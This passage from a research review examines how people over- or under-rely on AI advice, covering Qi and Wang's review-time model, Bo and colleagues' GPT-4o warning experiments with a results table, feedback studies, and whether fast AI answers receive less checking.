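Improving the AI always helps the first worker. The second worker does worse when the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, because the rate this worker expects from the AI rises to 49% and reviewing hardly seems worthwhile. This worker spends about half a minute reviewing each project, when eight minutes would be best, and completes fewer projects correctly than someone without AI.

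With these figures, having the AI can be worse than having none only if the worker overestimates *α* by more than about 80%, for example by expecting a 50% success rate when the real one is below 32%. Underestimating the AI never makes a better one harmful, but it can still lower the total. If the second worker expected a 21% success rate from an AI that was right half the time, the total would be 20.7 instead of 24, because the worker would spend too long on review.

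The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the worker cannot see which results need attention and so spends the same time on each. The second is that the AI's failures are no harder to fix than any others. The third is that a failed project earns nothing but does no further damage, which is why both workers in the last row skip review entirely and get half of their 48 projects wrong. Skipping review might be acceptable for advertising slogans but not for medicine labels.

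The paradox also requires the worker's belief to stay wrong as the AI improves. Qi and Wang argue that it might, because AI does well on some tasks and badly on others, companies replace models every few months, and people who ignore an AI's advice may never find out whether it was right. But the paradox occurs only if people overestimate stronger models by a lot, and there is little evidence that they do. In the survey of how people generalise from one answer to another, misplaced confidence was only slightly higher for GPT-4 than for much weaker models.

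### Warnings and what they cost

Bo and colleagues tested three ways to make people rely on GPT-4o more appropriately. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and two photographs of jars of beans, asking them to estimate how many beans each jar held. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with words highlighted in red or pink where the model's choice of word had been uncertain. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

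These are the results for the logic questions, on which the researchers made half of the advice wrong:

| Form of the advice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. The other two made people reject more wrong advice, but they also seem to have made people reject more correct advice, though this second effect could be chance. If it is real, highlighting helps only when the model is wrong in more than about 44% of disagreements, and leaving out the answer helps only when the model is wrong in more than about 30%. Remedies that make people more suspicious of all advice therefore become less useful as models improve.

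None of the three significantly improved the ratio on the jars or people's final accuracy on either task. Highlighting also lowered people's opinion of how accurate and helpful the advice was, and leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time they spent on the advice about the jars. The reminder took hardly any extra time, but participants saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it.

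Highlighting may have done little because it marks uncertain words rather than uncertain answers. A word can be uncertain simply because there are two ways to phrase a correct statement. Telling people how likely the whole answer is to be right, as in Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, seems more promising, but it still needs a trial that measures the decisions people make with such a system.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the advice. Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance, but their own experiment could not measure the effect because every group answered first. People given plain advice still followed 56% of the wrong suggestions, so thinking first does not solve the problem. It also adds roughly the time the task takes without AI, which may be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for sorting a guest list.

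Feedback on past accuracy has had mixed results. In the trivia experiment of January 2023, people's estimates of an AI's score improved quickly once they saw real scores. But in Shaw and Nave's third study, wrong advice still lowered people's accuracy, even though they earned a reward for each right answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. In another experiment, with 249 people, some participants overestimated their own ability and tended to ignore good advice. A tutorial that showed the AI's mistakes helped them use its advice better, but it may have made people who underestimated themselves rely on the AI less appropriately.

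Without feedback, people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they were right to follow or reject advice. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence in their answers to the logic questions rose more after they had followed or rejected advice wrongly than after they had done so correctly.

### Whether quick answers get less checking

If people check fast answers less carefully, a fast model could do more harm than its error rate suggests. None of the experiments in this section varied how quickly the AI answered, so they cannot show whether people do this. Shaw and Nave put some participants under time pressure, but that limited the time people had to think, not the time the model took to answer. Tan and colleagues tested delays in chat but did not measure how many wrong answers people accepted.

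Both fast and slow responses could plausibly make users more likely to accept wrong answers. An instant answer may arrive before the user has formed an opinion to compare it with, but users who take a long wait as a sign of effort may check a slow answer less.

Qi and Wang's formula suggests that even a well-informed person would have reason to check fast answers less, if the fixed time per project includes waiting for the AI. In the example with an AI that succeeds 20% of the time, suppose a faster model cuts that fixed time from ten minutes to five. The best review time then falls from about eight minutes to just over four, because starting another project takes less time. In eight hours, the worker completes about 25 projects correctly instead of 17, but the share that are correct falls from 64% to 48%, so the change is an improvement only if the failures do no harm.

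Researchers who varied only the delay would need to record how long people spent checking each answer and how many wrong answers they accepted. They would also need to include some tasks whose answers people can check at a glance, such as putting a list in alphabetical order, and some whose answers they cannot.
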